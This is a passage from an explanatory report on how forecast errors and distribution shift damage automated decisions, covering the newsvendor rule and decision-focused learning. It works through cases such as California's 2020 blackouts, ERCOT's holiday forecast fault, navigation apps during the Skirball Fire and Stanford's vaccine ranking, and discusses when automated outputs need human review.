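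Ordinary measures of accuracy don't distinguish errors that change the decision from errors that don't. In Liu's example of two routes, the cost of one route depends on a condition x, such as the weather. A line that fits the data closely puts the switch between routes at x = 4, although the right point is near 1, so it gives the wrong route for the values in between. A line with a much worse overall fit puts the switch near the right point and leads to nearly optimal choices. Liu concludes that new data should come from the region around the switch. More records above 4 would mainly improve accuracy where the choice is already clear.

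### Why the winning plan looks too cheap

A plan can have the lowest forecast cost because it is cheap or because its forecast is too low. As the number of similar plans grows, it becomes more likely that the forecast is too low.

Suppose a depot picks the road with the lowest forecast cost from ten roads that all actually cost 100. The forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The lowest forecast will be about 85 on average, and with a hundred roads it would be about 75. With ten roads, the depot therefore budgets about 85 on average and pays 100, although none of its forecasts is biased. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

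Every road in this example costs the same, so the depot's budget is wrong but there is no regret. Regret appears when the depot forecasts some costs less accurately than others. Suppose it knows for certain that the main road costs 100. Ten little-used tracks cost 110 each, and their forecasts have a standard deviation of 20. Each track has a 31% chance of a forecast below 100, but the chance that at least one of the ten has such a forecast is over 97%. The depot therefore almost always chooses a track and pays 10 too much. If the standard deviation were 5, it would choose a track about 21% of the time.

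Distribution shift can widen these errors. In a flood, forecasts may be least reliable for minor roads that hardly appear in the records, and the optimiser is then most likely to choose one of those roads. A signal controller trained in a simulator faces a similar risk, because a search through many settings favours those whose benefits the simulator overstates. Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, cite research showing that noise in price forecasts also causes overly frequent trading when batteries are used to store electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive.

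### When the error lies in a constraint

The forecasts so far have affected how plans rank by cost. A forecast can also be part of a constraint, where it determines which plans are allowed. Suppose the depot must send at least as many boxes as the clinics will need, and the forecast is 300. If each box costs money, the cheapest allowed plan sends exactly 300. Optimisers tend to produce plans like this, at the edge of what the constraints allow. If demand is as likely to be above the forecast as below it, the plan falls short on half of all days.

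The inequality for regret assumes that the depot can carry out either plan, so it doesn't cover a flood that closes the hill road. A truck sent that way never arrives, which is a different problem from a trip that costs 105 instead of 98. The loss then depends on what happens next, such as whether a second truck can go another way, and the optimiser's cost function may not account for that.

A forecast that is too high is harder to notice than one that is too low. The optimiser rules out cheaper plans that would have worked, and the only sign is a larger bill. PJM's high forecasts during Winter Storm Fern contributed to a larger bill in this way.

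One remedy for shortages is to replace the hard constraint with a penalty for each missing box. The forecast error then becomes part of the cost that the optimiser minimises. Liu notes that the classical newsvendor problem can be written with an uncertain constraint or, equivalently, with a cost for each unit of error.

### The newsvendor rule

The problem takes its name from a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. Let q be the stock, D the uncertain demand, c_u the cost of each unit short and c_o the cost of each unit left over. The average cost is

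c_u · E[max(D − q, 0)] + c_o · E[max(q − D, 0)],

where E denotes an average over the possible values of D.

To find the best q, consider adding one more box. Let F(q) be the probability that demand is no higher than q. With probability 1 − F(q), a patient needs the extra box, and it saves c_u. With probability F(q), nobody needs it, and it costs c_o. Adding boxes pays until the two effects balance:

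c_u · (1 − F(q)) = c_o · F(q), so F(q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

The depot should therefore stock this quantile of demand rather than the average. If a shortage costs 9 per box and a surplus costs 1, the quantile is 9/10. For normally distributed demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the 90% quantile is 100 + 1.28 × 10, or 112.8 boxes. The average cost at this stock level is 17.5. Stocking 100 boxes would raise the average cost to 39.9, even if the depot had forecast average demand perfectly.

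Now suppose the distribution of demand changes and the depot still stocks 112.8.

| Demand (mean, standard deviation) | Chance of shortage | Expected shortage | Average cost | Best stock | Average cost at best stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 10 (as planned) | 10% | 0.47 | 17.5 | 112.8 | 17.5 |
| 120, 10 | 76% | 8.6 | 78.5 | 132.8 | 17.5 |
| 80, 10 | 0.05% | 0.001 | 32.8 | 92.8 | 17.5 |
| 100, 20 | 26% | 3.2 | 44.4 | 125.6 | 35.1 |

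A 20% rise in the mean makes the expected shortage 18 times as large. A 20% fall does much less damage, because surplus boxes are cheap. In the last row, costs more than double even though the mean is unchanged, so a depot that monitored only whether its forecasts were right on average would not detect the problem.

If the depot knew each day's demand in advance, it would stock exactly that amount and incur neither cost, so every average cost in the table is also an average regret. Mukherjee and Panda split average regret into a part that no forecast could remove, given the information available, and a part that a better method could. In the second row, 17.5 of the regret comes from not knowing each day's demand in advance, and the other 61 comes from planning for the wrong distribution.

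The rule also shows why rare events are so difficult to plan for when the stakes are high. If a shortage costs 999 times as much as a surplus, the depot should stock up to the 99.9% quantile, which demand exceeds about one day in a thousand. Three years of daily records contain about one such day. The normal distribution gives a stock of 130.9, but this figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution and is far too low if floods occasionally push demand to 200.

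### Training a forecast for the decision

Decision-focused learning fits a forecast to minimise the average regret of the resulting plans on past data, rather than the squared difference between ĉ and c. For the newsvendor, the modeller can fit the stock level directly by setting a penalty of 9 for each box short and 1 for each box over. With enough records, this gives 112.8 boxes, while minimising squared error gives 100.

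Fitting the model is harder when the decision is a choice between routes. As the forecast for the hill road falls from 205 to 101, regret stays at zero, then jumps when the forecast drops below 100. Most training methods improve a model in small steps and need a slope to follow, but here the slope is zero nearly everywhere. Researchers therefore replace regret with a smoother function that is easier to minimise, such as the well-known SPO+ ("smart predict-then-optimize").

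According to Liu, decision-focused learning can outperform ordinary training when the model is too simple for the data, as when a straight line has to represent a curve. The line can't fit everywhere, so it should fit best near the point where the best plan changes. When the model family contains the true relation, decision-focused learning tends to need more data than ordinary training, because turning a forecast into a decision discards much of the information in it. For example, forecasts of 205 and 101 lead to the same route, so the model learns the same thing from both. In Sierra Leone, a related step, giving more weight to facilities likely to run short, added only slightly to the benefit in tests on past data.

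A second advantage appears when the cost of a plan depends on the product of two uncertain quantities. Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, in *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing*, examine systems that forecast each quantity's average separately and then multiply the results. Suppose a clinic usually has 10 patients a day who each travel 10 minutes, but on one day in ten a flood raises both figures to 110. The averages are 20 patients and 20 minutes, which suggests 400 patient-minutes a day. The true average is

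0.9 × 10 × 10 + 0.1 × 110 × 110 = 1,300.

If another site would reliably cost 600, an optimiser that uses the separate averages chooses the wrong site. Both averages are exactly right, so more data would not help. The optimiser errs because it does not account for the two quantities rising together, as they often do in an emergency.

Cameron and colleagues prove that the loss from this mistake can grow without limit as the problems get larger, but that separate averages are sufficient when the quantities enter the cost linearly. In their simulations of where to place facilities, the two-step method's disadvantage grew as travel time and demand became more closely correlated. They could not check how much this matters in practice because none of the published applications they reviewed came with raw data.

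None of this makes a forecast robust to distribution shift. The newsvendor model trained on old records to stock 112.8 still incurs the full loss in the table when mean demand rises to 120. Decision-focused learning can add another weakness, because it concentrates accuracy near the point where the best plan currently changes. If the cost of the fixed route in Liu's example tripled, that point would move to a region where training put little weight on accuracy. A forecast trained for general accuracy might then do better, even with equally old data.

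### Battery trading under a price cap

Mukherjee and Panda found a case in which the step after the forecast undermines this kind of training. India's day-ahead electricity market has capped prices at 10 rupees per kilowatt-hour since April 2023. If a model forecasts a higher price, a battery operator may lower the forecast to the cap. Actual prices cannot exceed the cap, so this can only reduce the forecast error.

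Capping price forecasts can make them more accurate and still ruin the decision. In one example, a battery can buy one unit of electricity in one period and sell it in the next, at a total trading cost of 4. The true prices are 5 and 10, so the trade would earn 1. The forecasts are 7 and 14, which give an expected profit of 3, so the optimiser makes the trade. Capping the forecasts at 10 corrects the second price but leaves the first at 7. The optimiser then expects a loss of 1 and rejects the profitable trade.

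| | Forecast prices | Forecast difference | Mean squared error | Decision | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 7 and 14 | 7 | 10 | Trade | 1 |
| After the cut | 7 and 10 | 3 | 2 | Do not trade | 0 |

The battery earns money from the difference between prices, so a forecast that is too high by the same amount in every period does little harm, and none if the battery loses no energy. Decision-focused training therefore penalises errors in the overall level only slightly, and the forecasts in the study came out too high. Reducing forecasts above the cap to the cap then removed price differences that the model had forecast correctly.

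The researchers compared five decision-focused variants with simpler forecasts on 1,158 days held out of training. An equal-weight average of three statistical forecasts had the lowest regret. It beat the best decision-focused variant by 47,000 rupees per megawatt a year, about 0.7% of the profit perfect foresight would have earned. They also tested the forecasts on 53 later days, when 62% of the price periods were at the cap. No decision-focused variant beat the averaged forecast on those days either, although most of the differences were not statistically significant.

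The gap on the long test is small, and part of the problem was incomplete training. When Mukherjee and Panda trained the model for 150 steps at each refit, the overall level of its forecasts was off by about 2,450 rupees per megawatt-hour, nearly a quarter of the price cap. With 5,000 steps, the error fell to about 430. They limit their conclusion to the versions they tested and mention another study that reports strong results for decision-focused learning in energy storage.

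### Shifts that harm a decision

Before relying on a forecast, an operator may want to know which change in conditions would do the most damage. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024) argue in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* that the usual approach, searching for the shift that most reduces the model's accuracy, can identify the wrong shift to prepare for.

One example is an emergency room with a limited supply of a treatment and two types of patient. Outcomes for the first type are hard to predict, but these patients almost never need the treatment. The model predicts outcomes for the second type fairly well, but their needs vary widely. A search for the conditions that most reduce the model's accuracy will select a room full of first-type patients, although almost any allocation would then be good enough. Allocation is harder when there are many patients of the second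 type, because staff must choose between people with different needs and small prediction errors can change who gets treated.

Ren and colleagues tested the idea on US census data. In one task, a decision maker has a fixed number of places in a support programme and gives them to the people most likely to have a low income, according to the model. Each state forms a separate group. The researchers' algorithm adjusts the weight given to each state, and to each person within a state, to make a chosen measure as bad as possible without exceeding a set limit on the total change.

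They then measured the loss from the decisions under the shift that most reduced accuracy. For the income task, this loss averaged only 14% of the loss under the shift that most harmed the decisions, so an operator who tested only the first shift would have greatly underestimated the risk. Even a modest change to the allocation rule, such as making the cost of helping someone depend on their education, could change which shift was worst.

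The 14% comes from one of several combinations of task and measure. The data describe real people, but the allocation problems were invented. The method can give more weight to people or days already in the data but cannot add a kind of day that the data lack, which limits its use for emergencies. At the depot, it could test a month full of past heatwaves but not the district's first flood.

Replacing a plan that is already in use takes time and money, so an operator needs to know whether a change in conditions has made it bad enough to replace. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) illustrates this with two police districts. If demand grows evenly across the city, a standard statistical test will detect a shift, but the old boundary between the districts is still the best. If the same demand moves to one corner, the boundary should change.

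Their method, called RADAR, tests the plan itself. It first infers how the planners weighed their goals, such as response time against officers' workload, from the plan they originally chose. It then splits recent data at random into two halves. The first half serves to calculate the best plan for current conditions, and the second to compare the old plan's cost with the new one's. The test statistic is

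T = √m · (Δ − τ) / s,

where m is the number of observations in the second half, Δ the average extra cost of the old plan, τ the extra cost that the operator will tolerate and s the standard deviation of the cost differences. Suppose the old plan costs 12 more per day over 50 days, with a tolerance of 5 and a standard deviation of 20. T is then about 2.5, above the usual one-sided threshold of 1.64, so the operator should revise the plan.

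Splitting the days into one set for making a new plan and another for judging it protects against the optimiser's curse. A plan judged on the days that shaped it would look better than it is, and the test would lead to too many changes.

Zheng and colleagues report that RADAR separated harmful from harmless shifts more reliably than tests that ignore the decision, both in synthetic problems and in police-zone planning. But RADAR assumes that the original plan was optimal when the planners chose it and is still feasible. It also needs a sample from the new conditions, so it is better suited to lasting drift than to a storm that closes roads for two days.

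### California's blackouts of August 2020

CAISO manages the grid for about 80% of California's electricity demand. On the evenings of 14 and 15 August 2020, during an extreme heatwave across the western United States, it ordered utilities to cut off customers in rotation. The *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020), by CAISO and two state agencies, CPUC and CEC, counts about 492,000 affected customers on the first evening and 321,000 on the second. The cuts lasted between 8 minutes and two and a half hours.

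WECC's *August 2020 Heatwave Event Analysis Report* found that many organisations in the region underestimated the next day's demand, but CAISO's own forecast error at the peak was below 2% on both days. The bids of the companies that buy electricity for homes and businesses were much further from actual demand.

| Time of peak | Actual demand | CAISO's forecast | Demand in bids |
|---|---|---|---|
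| 14 August, 16:56 | 46,802 MW | 45,977 MW | 43,416 MW |
| 15 August, 17:37 | 44,957 MW | 45,516 MW | 41,523 MW |

Like PJM, CAISO schedules the next day in two rounds, first from the bids and then from its own forecast. In a small invented example of what went wrong, supply is 100, customers will need 95, and exporters want to send 10 to neighbouring states. If companies bid to buy the full 95, total demand is 105 and the optimiser must reject 5 of the exports, which have lower priority. If they bid for only 88, the total is 98 and the optimiser accepts every export. On the real days, bids from financial traders made supply look even more plentiful. These traders promise to sell power in the day-ahead market and buy it back the next day, without owning a power plant.

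The second round should have caught the problem. It removes the financial bids and replaces the companies' demand with the operator's forecast, so in the example demand would be 105 and supply 100. No schedule can meet that demand, so the software has to break one of its constraints. CAISO's software calculated two answers. The scheduling run, which came first, cut exports before relaxing the rule that supply must equal demand. The pricing run then relaxed that rule and left the exports in place.

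CAISO originally used the schedule from the scheduling run, but in 2014 it switched to the schedule from the pricing run to make schedules and prices consistent. The change made sense in markets that set energy prices, but the second round doesn't produce energy schedules and didn't need it. The calculation did register the shortage, as slides by CAISO (2020) list violations of the balance rule in the peak hours. But the final schedule still contained exports that the system could not support.

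This mattered the next day, because CAISO put exports that had passed the second round ahead of customers in its own area. *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020), by CAISO's independent market monitor, found about 2,900 MW of scheduled exports to the Southwest. On 14 August, CAISO cut only about 90 MW of exports while asking utilities to disconnect about 1,000 MW of customer demand. On 15 August, it cut only about 30 MW of exports and asked utilities to disconnect about 500 MW. Starting more gas plants was not an option, since all but one of those available were already in the plan.

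Cutting exports might not have prevented the blackouts. California was also importing electricity in real time during the blackouts, an average of 1,346 MW on the first evening and 530 MW on the second. Much of the imported power came from the same neighbours that were receiving exports, and they might have sent less if their own purchases had been cancelled. The joint analysis also found that plants with no contractual duty to serve California were producing more than the state exported.

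Both reports conclude that the blackouts had no single cause. The state had planned for a summer peak with an even chance of being exceeded, plus a 15% margin. It also focused on the hour of highest demand, although demand is now harder to meet later, as the sun sets. Between 16:56 and 18:51 on 14 August, wind and solar output fell by 5,431 MW, more than demand did. A damaged transmission line reduced imports by about 650 MW, and several large gas plants failed suddenly. CAISO's *Final Root Cause Analysis of the August 2020 Outages Posted* (2021) announced that further data had confirmed the preliminary findings.

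Neither report lists a learned model among the causes. Some companies may have used one to prepare their bids, but market participants decided to bid low and to export. The rule that kept the exports in the schedule was ordinary software that CAISO had specified, and it would have applied even if the demand forecast had been perfect.

CAISO stopped using the pricing run for the second round's schedule from 5 September 2020 and changed the priority of exports that failed that round. Another heatwave arrived that weekend and forecast demand exceeded the August level, but CAISO avoided further blackouts. The market monitor believes the changes played a key role in improving supply between 5 and 7 September, although customers also used less electricity than CAISO had forecast, largely because of voluntary conservation.

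## Outputs that take effect without review

A bad forecast or faulty rule does harm only when a person or machine carries out the resulting plan. Many plans take effect without review because they are urgent or because there are too many to read.

### Too little time or too many outputs

About every five minutes, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the Texas grid, tells power plants how much to produce. A storm report by ERCOT (2023) includes the interval from 6:55 to 7:00 on 23 December 2022, a morning when demand was rising steeply. If a dispatcher had spent two minutes checking the instructions for hundreds of plants, the plants would have stayed on their old ones for 40% of that interval. In California, CAISO's dispatchers do review such instructions before they go out, but in a few minutes they can probably catch only gross errors.

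Traffic signals leave even less time for review. The learned controller that Rodrigues and Azevedo tested picks a phase every ten seconds. If all of Boston's roughly 900 signal-controlled junctions had one, they would make about 5,400 choices a minute. At five seconds per choice, checking them all would take 450 people on duty at once. Green Light avoids this problem because its engineers approve lasting changes to a signal plan rather than each green light.

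A driver who asks a navigation app for a route expects an answer within seconds, and no company could employ enough people to review every route. The driver can refuse the route, but drivers use the app because they don't know the state of the roads ahead, so they can't judge the route well.

Stock orders leave more time for review, at least a few hours for a hospital's platelets and up to three months for clinics in Sierra Leone, but their volume makes them hard to check. Sierra Leone's system covers more than 70 products at more than 1,000 facilities, or at least 70,000 quantities per round. Checking each for ten seconds would take one person 194 hours, almost five working weeks, so reviewers have to concentrate on totals and on figures that look odd. They will probably miss a figure that is wrong but looks normal, such as a forecast that is too low because of repeated stock-outs.

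### Approval by habit

People can also approve outputs without checking them, even when review is required. Suppose the depot's plan is wrong on one day in 200. A dispatcher who approves every plan unread will approve a bad one less than twice a year on average, and will finish work earlier than a colleague who reads them all. For months at a time, their results could be identical. Each good plan also makes reading the next one seem less worthwhile.

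Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the aid failed to announce an event, these participants were more likely to miss it than those who worked without an aid. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and other instruments, which were always correct and available.

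The depot's dispatcher could make either mistake. If the software doesn't warn that a bridge is closed, the dispatcher might not think to ask. If it recommends 30 boxes instead of 300, the dispatcher might load 30 despite having a note from the clinics on the desk. The experiment used a flight simulator rather than a control room, so an operator can't use it to estimate how often its own staff would make these mistakes. It does show that people don't always use correct information when they have it.

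### The holiday error in Texas

Winter Storm Elliott reached Texas on 22 December 2022. ERCOT normally relies on demand models that its staff build with Itron software, and it keeps models from General Electric (GE) as a backup. According to S&P Global, an upgrade to the Itron software went live on 6 December. The new version applied holidays differently, so ERCOT's models subtracted the usual holiday drop in demand twice.

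Suppose demand on a cold working day would be 70 GW and a holiday lowers it by 4 GW. The correct holiday forecast is 66 GW, but the upgraded models would give 62 GW. Both versions would forecast 70 GW on a working day, so a fault like this can stay hidden until the first holiday, which in this case came with a record storm.

ERCOT's staff noticed the problem because the forecasts for 23 and 24 December were "obviously too low", as ERCOT's report put it, and they switched to the backup. Staff did review the forecasts, but this error was fairly easy to catch. They might have mistaken an error of 1 GW for ordinary uncertainty about the weather.

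The backup's forecasts were also too low. According to S&P Global, its day-ahead forecasts were 8% below the actual peak on 22 December and 4% below it on 23 December. ERCOT's charts show errors of 1.5% and 4.3% for the next two days. On 20 December, the forecast for Christmas morning was 47,961 MW, 21% below what customers eventually used. A doubled holiday effect would lower the forecast, but the weather forecasts were also changing a great deal, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

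ERCOT reported that the backup was less sophisticated than the in-house models but still better than those models with the holiday fault. Calvin Opheim, an ERCOT forecaster, instead compared the backup with the upgraded models as they would have performed without the fault. In a February 2023 presentation quoted by S&P Global, he wrote that the backup had "higher forecast errors than if the Itron models had been operational", because its models could use only one provider's weather forecast. Both statements can be true, but on the day staff could choose only between the faulty models and the less sophisticated backup, and they seem to have chosen correctly.

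Itron disputes part of this account. Frank Monforte, its director of forecasting solutions, told S&P Global that "this was not an issue with the software". He understood that ERCOT had not had a chance to test the enhancements thoroughly and so chose to rely on other forecasts. ERCOT attributes the double counting to a change in the vendor's software, though it also plans to improve its testing of upgrades and include holidays among the test cases. GE said it was confident in its software, even in extreme weather, and was helping ERCOT to configure it properly. Nobody outside these organisations appears to have published a check of these claims.

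The low forecasts did not bring Texas close to blackouts. *Review of Winter Storm Elliott*, a presentation to ERCOT's board (Woodfin, 2023), explains that the operator had prepared for more demand than its models projected and used cautious forecasts of wind and solar output. Operating reserves never fell below 4,052 MW, well above the 2,300 MW at which ERCOT declares an emergency. Wholesale prices rose above $4,400 per megawatt-hour on the morning of 23 December, but ERCOT's report does not say how much the forecast contributed.

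Woodfin gives another reason for the low forecasts, one that would have affected any model. The only colder days in the previous 15 years came during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, when ERCOT had to cut customers off. Meters recorded an hourly peak of 69,812 MW, but ERCOT estimates that demand would have reached 76,819 MW without the cuts. The best examples of extreme cold in the data therefore understate demand, as a clinic's records do when it has run out of medicine.

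### Errors that operators share

Itron's software forecasts about 65% of the peak electricity load at nine North American grid operators, according to S&P Global. A fault at a shared supplier could affect several grids at once.

Suppose nine grids of equal size each have a forecast error with a standard deviation of σ = 3% of demand. The standard deviation of the error in their combined demand is

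σ · √((1 + 8ρ)/9),

where ρ is the correlation between any two grids' errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and they partly cancel, which leaves a combined error of 1%. At a correlation of 0.5, the combined error is 2.2%. If all nine make the same error, it is the full 3%. No single operator would see a difference in its own accuracy, but an operator that runs short would find its neighbours short as well. This matters because grids help each other through imports. ERCOT itself was importing about 1,139 MW at its peak on 23 December.

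Operators that use the same software can still make different forecasts, because each fits its models to its own records and settings. A badly fitted model in one region therefore does not necessarily affect another. But a fault in how the software treats holidays could affect several operators if they installed the same upgrade in the same month. Neither ERCOT nor S&P Global reports that any other operator double-counted Christmas in 2022.

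Forecasts during Elliott were too low across much of the country even though operators used different suppliers. SPP, for example, combined GE's software with Enverus's and its own. The same storm and the same lack of comparable days explain these errors better than a shared vendor does. A second supplier protects an operator only from faults that the two suppliers don't share. When ERCOT switched to a backup from another company, the backup did not repeat the holiday mistake, but it had no more examples of extreme cold to draw on.

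### Empty streets near the Skirball Fire

In December 2017, the Skirball Fire closed the 405 freeway in Los Angeles. Navigation apps recommend the route with the shortest predicted travel time, and they treat a street with no traffic as a fast one. That is normally correct, but near the fire some streets were empty because residents had fled or the police had closed them. If a closed back street takes six minutes without traffic and the main road now takes 30, an app will recommend the back street unless its data include the closure.

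According to an account published by the television station KARE 11 (2017), the app Waze offered a USA TODAY reporter covering the fire a route to the Getty Center museum through the neighbourhood of Bel Air. A police officer was standing at the junction to stop drivers because the road led into the fire, but the app showed neither the closure nor the fire. Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) reported that officials at closed roads had to turn back cars that apps had sent there.

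*LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (LAist, 2017) reported that the Los Angeles police advised drivers near the fire not to use navigation apps. A city council motion described by MyNewsLA claimed that the apps had directed drivers into evacuation areas because their data showed no traffic there. LAist treats this explanation as a possibility. Outsiders could not confirm it because the companies' routing methods are proprietary, but it fits how the apps usually choose side streets.

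Waze, which Google owns, replied that on an ordinary day it would have marked such streets as off limits within an hour or two. A spokesperson said the company had worked hard to update its maps on Wednesday afternoon and that the police warning relied on information from that morning. Waze later listed about 110 closed stretches of road and the locations of 16 shelters. Waze and Google had not answered LAist's questions by the time LAist published its article.

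Part of the delay came from human review. The city's transportation department told LAist that reports of closed roads pass through several checks, starting with officers in the field, before they reach Waze. Nobody had sent the apps the boundaries of the evacuation zone. The apps' routes went straight to drivers, so drivers received wrong routes sooner than the information that could have corrected them. The checks are useful for most of the year, since a false closure could send thousands of cars through a residential street. During a fire, a missing closure is more dangerous than a false one because it could kill people, whereas a false one delays some drivers by a few minutes.

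Drivers could reject the routes, but the apps gave them little reason to. KARE 11 reports that on the following day, Waze, Google Maps and Apple Maps all suggested back roads for a trip north of the city without mentioning that fires had closed the usual route. A driver who learns only that a back road is faster can't tell whether the detour is routine or dangerous.

### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to rank its staff for its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Only seven of its more than 1,300 residents (doctors in training) made the first round, although many of them treated COVID-19 patients every day. *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), a ProPublica report carried by Route Fifty, found that higher-ranking doctors with less risk of catching the virus from patients had been chosen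 instead.

In *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, Ross and Brodwin (2020) describe the formula as a set of hand-written rules based on age, job and public health guidance. Karen Hao, who covered the story for MIT Technology Review, told Marketplace that it was not especially complex. Because the formula was not a learned model, distribution shift in training data can't have caused the failure, although the case resembles a distribution-shift failure.

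NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020) describes an email in which a chief resident said that Stanford's vaccine allocation formula considered age and the unit where a person worked. Residents apparently had no assigned unit, and most were young. Suppose a hypothetical formula gives up to 50 points for age and up to 50 for the unit's infection risk. A 29-year-old resident gets 10 points for age and none for risk, because the unit is blank. A 68-year-old doctor who belongs to a busy ward but has seen patients only by video since March gets 48 for age and 40 for risk, a total of 88 against the resident's 10.

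Filling in the blank would not have been enough, because even with the full 50 points for risk the resident would have only 60. The older doctor's score is also wrong, because it reflects where that doctor worked before the pandemic. The relation between job and exposure had since changed, but the rule still used the old one. Andrew Beam of Harvard told Ross and Brodwin that this mismatch was the fundamental problem. Ross and Brodwin also suggest that the formula may have been designed to prevent deaths more than infections, which would have favoured older staff even if every record had been correct.

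At Stanford, the problem was failed review more than a lack of review. A neurology resident told NPR that people had reviewed the results several times. In a letter on Thursday 17 December, the chief residents wrote that they understood leaders had learned of the error on Tuesday and decided not to revise the list before its release. If so, the reviewers had the time and authority to correct it, and automation bias is not the main explanation. If they learned of it later, they may have trusted the ranking. The public record doesn't show which happened.

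About 100 residents and fellows protested on Friday. A Stanford manager told them the algorithm "clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). Stanford's leaders then apologised in an email to staff, took "complete responsibility" and admitted they should have addressed the errors sooner. They did not answer NPR's request to explain the formula. A spokesperson later told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford had quickly revised its plan so that front-line workers, including residents, had priority, and had set up a new committee to represent everyone affected.

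Someone who didn't understand the formula could still have noticed the problem by counting the residents on the list, since there were only seven. Reading the 5,000 names one at a time would have been a poor way to find it, because each name might have looked reasonable on its own.

### What happens when many operators use AI

Each of these cases concerns a single system. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, simulated a grid on which more and more companies use AI to make decisions. They adapted a game that other researchers had published in 2020, in which the players are companies that generate electricity and companies that buy it for consumers. The grid's total welfare is the buyers' benefit minus the generators' costs and a large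 penalty for any gap between supply and demand.

At each step, the simulation picks one company at random and lets it change its plan, unless a simulated communication failure has cut it off. The company chooses action a with a probability proportional to

exp(T · u(a)),

where u(a) is the action's value to the company and T determines how strongly it favours the best one. If T is 1 and two actions are worth 10 and 8, the company picks the better one 88% of the time. It therefore usually chooses well but makes an occasional mistake.

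In the main experiment, a company with AI could consider every possible action, while one without AI could consider only actions close to its current plan. The researchers gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 companies of each kind, and also to six companies of only one kind. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting.

With a few AI users, welfare rose to near its maximum, which is close to zero on the model's scale, and stayed there. Final welfare averaged about −15,000 with one AI user of each kind and about −16,000 with three. With more AI users, welfare reached the maximum faster, but more runs then fell towards a much worse state, at around −4.5 million. In the researchers' version of the original game, where every company can consider every action, no run that settled in this state recovered. The paper is not entirely consistent about whether these falls begin at six AI users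 of each kind or at a somewhat higher number.

The size of the mistakes explains this. Suppose each company without AI can change its output by at most 5 units per turn. If one of them wrongly cuts 5 units, the next company can make up for it at once. If a company with AI wrongly cuts 40, the others need eight turns of 5 units to make up for it, provided that nobody makes another mistake. Companies with a narrow range of options thus act as a buffer. When the researchers restricted the AI users to nearby actions as well, the runs settled at about −970,000, which is far worse than with a few unrestricted AI users but much better than the collapsed state.

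The researchers also tested three other advantages of AI, one at a time: more frequent decisions, fewer communication failures and a stronger tendency to pick the best action. None caused a similar decline. More frequent decisions alone did no damage in this model, which somewhat supports automatic operation. A RAND summary attributes the decline partly to companies without AI having trouble interpreting the unexpected moves of companies with it, but the paper puts more weight on the limited ability of companies without AI to compensate.

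These results justify further study but are weak evidence about real grids. The model represents "AI" as a wider menu of options, without forecasts, training data or distribution shift. It also leaves out overloaded lines, cascading failures and any central operator, such as PJM or ERCOT, that could coordinate a recovery. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the original game, and they warn that other algorithms might behave differently. Their recommendation to keep human oversight or confine AI to less critical positions is sensible, but the simulations did not test it because they included no human reviewer.

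### The case for acting without review

People who favour automatic operation argue that it is fast, treats like cases alike and avoids human mistakes. Speed is the strongest argument where a late answer is useless. In a separate study that RAND describes, researchers modelled a very cold week in Europe with AI systems that continuously adjust the heating and cooling of commercial and industrial buildings. Nobody could approve each adjustment by hand. The systems more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. These results also come from a model, and the researchers measured the benefit when the adjustments worked as intended.

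The need for speed is a much weaker reason to skip review when a decision lasts. ERCOT needed a new dispatch every five minutes, but its staff had far longer to decide which forecast to trust. Stanford could have delayed its list for a headcount. Even on the roads around the Skirball Fire, where each driver needed a route within seconds, one decision to block an area would have corrected thousands of routes. A system may have to act on each output immediately, but people can still have time to check the data and rules behind all of them.

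Applying a wrong rule consistently repeats the same mistake in every case, as Stanford's formula did across its departments. If each department had chosen its own candidates, some would probably have favoured senior staff and others would have put residents first, but it is unlikely that almost every resident would have missed out. Using a single formula also made the mistake easier to find and correct, since one revised rule could fix every case.

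Human reviewers have a mixed record. ERCOT's staff caught a fault that would have made the forecast worse. PJM's manual adjustments during the same storm helped one day and did harm the next, and Boston's engineers approved many signal changes they later reversed. Reviewers seem to do best when an output is plainly absurd, but the Stanford case suggests that even then someone has to act on what they find.

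A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the chance that an output is bad, r the share of bad outputs that a reviewer stops, H the harm each one would do and d the average cost of review, including delay. Review is worthwhile if

p · r · H > d.

Suppose a bad output causes harm H of 1,000, delaying an output for review causes harm d of 1, and the reviewer stops half of all bad outputs. On ordinary days, when one output in 1,000 is bad, review prevents an average harm of 0.5 per output but causes harm of 1, so the operator should let the system act without review. In a storm, when one output in ten is bad, the same review would prevent an average harm of 50. But the storm also makes delay more harmful, and reviewers who are handling several emergencies may stop only one bad output in 20. Review then prevents an average harm of only 5, so it does more harm than good if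 d has risen to 10.

The best policy for ordinary days can therefore be wrong in an emergency, and adding a reviewer does not automatically fix this. Operators can estimate d from their own deadlines, but the reports on Texas, Los Angeles and Stanford do not measure r. An operator could measure it much as Skitka and colleagues did, by showing reviewers known errors during an exercise and counting how many they stop.

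## Testing for events that are rare in the data

Operators can't create a record storm to test a forecast, the way they can plant known errors to test their reviewers. They usually judge a forecast by its average error over months of mostly ordinary days, so a forecast can score well and still fail in the week when failure does the most damage.

### What an average leaves out

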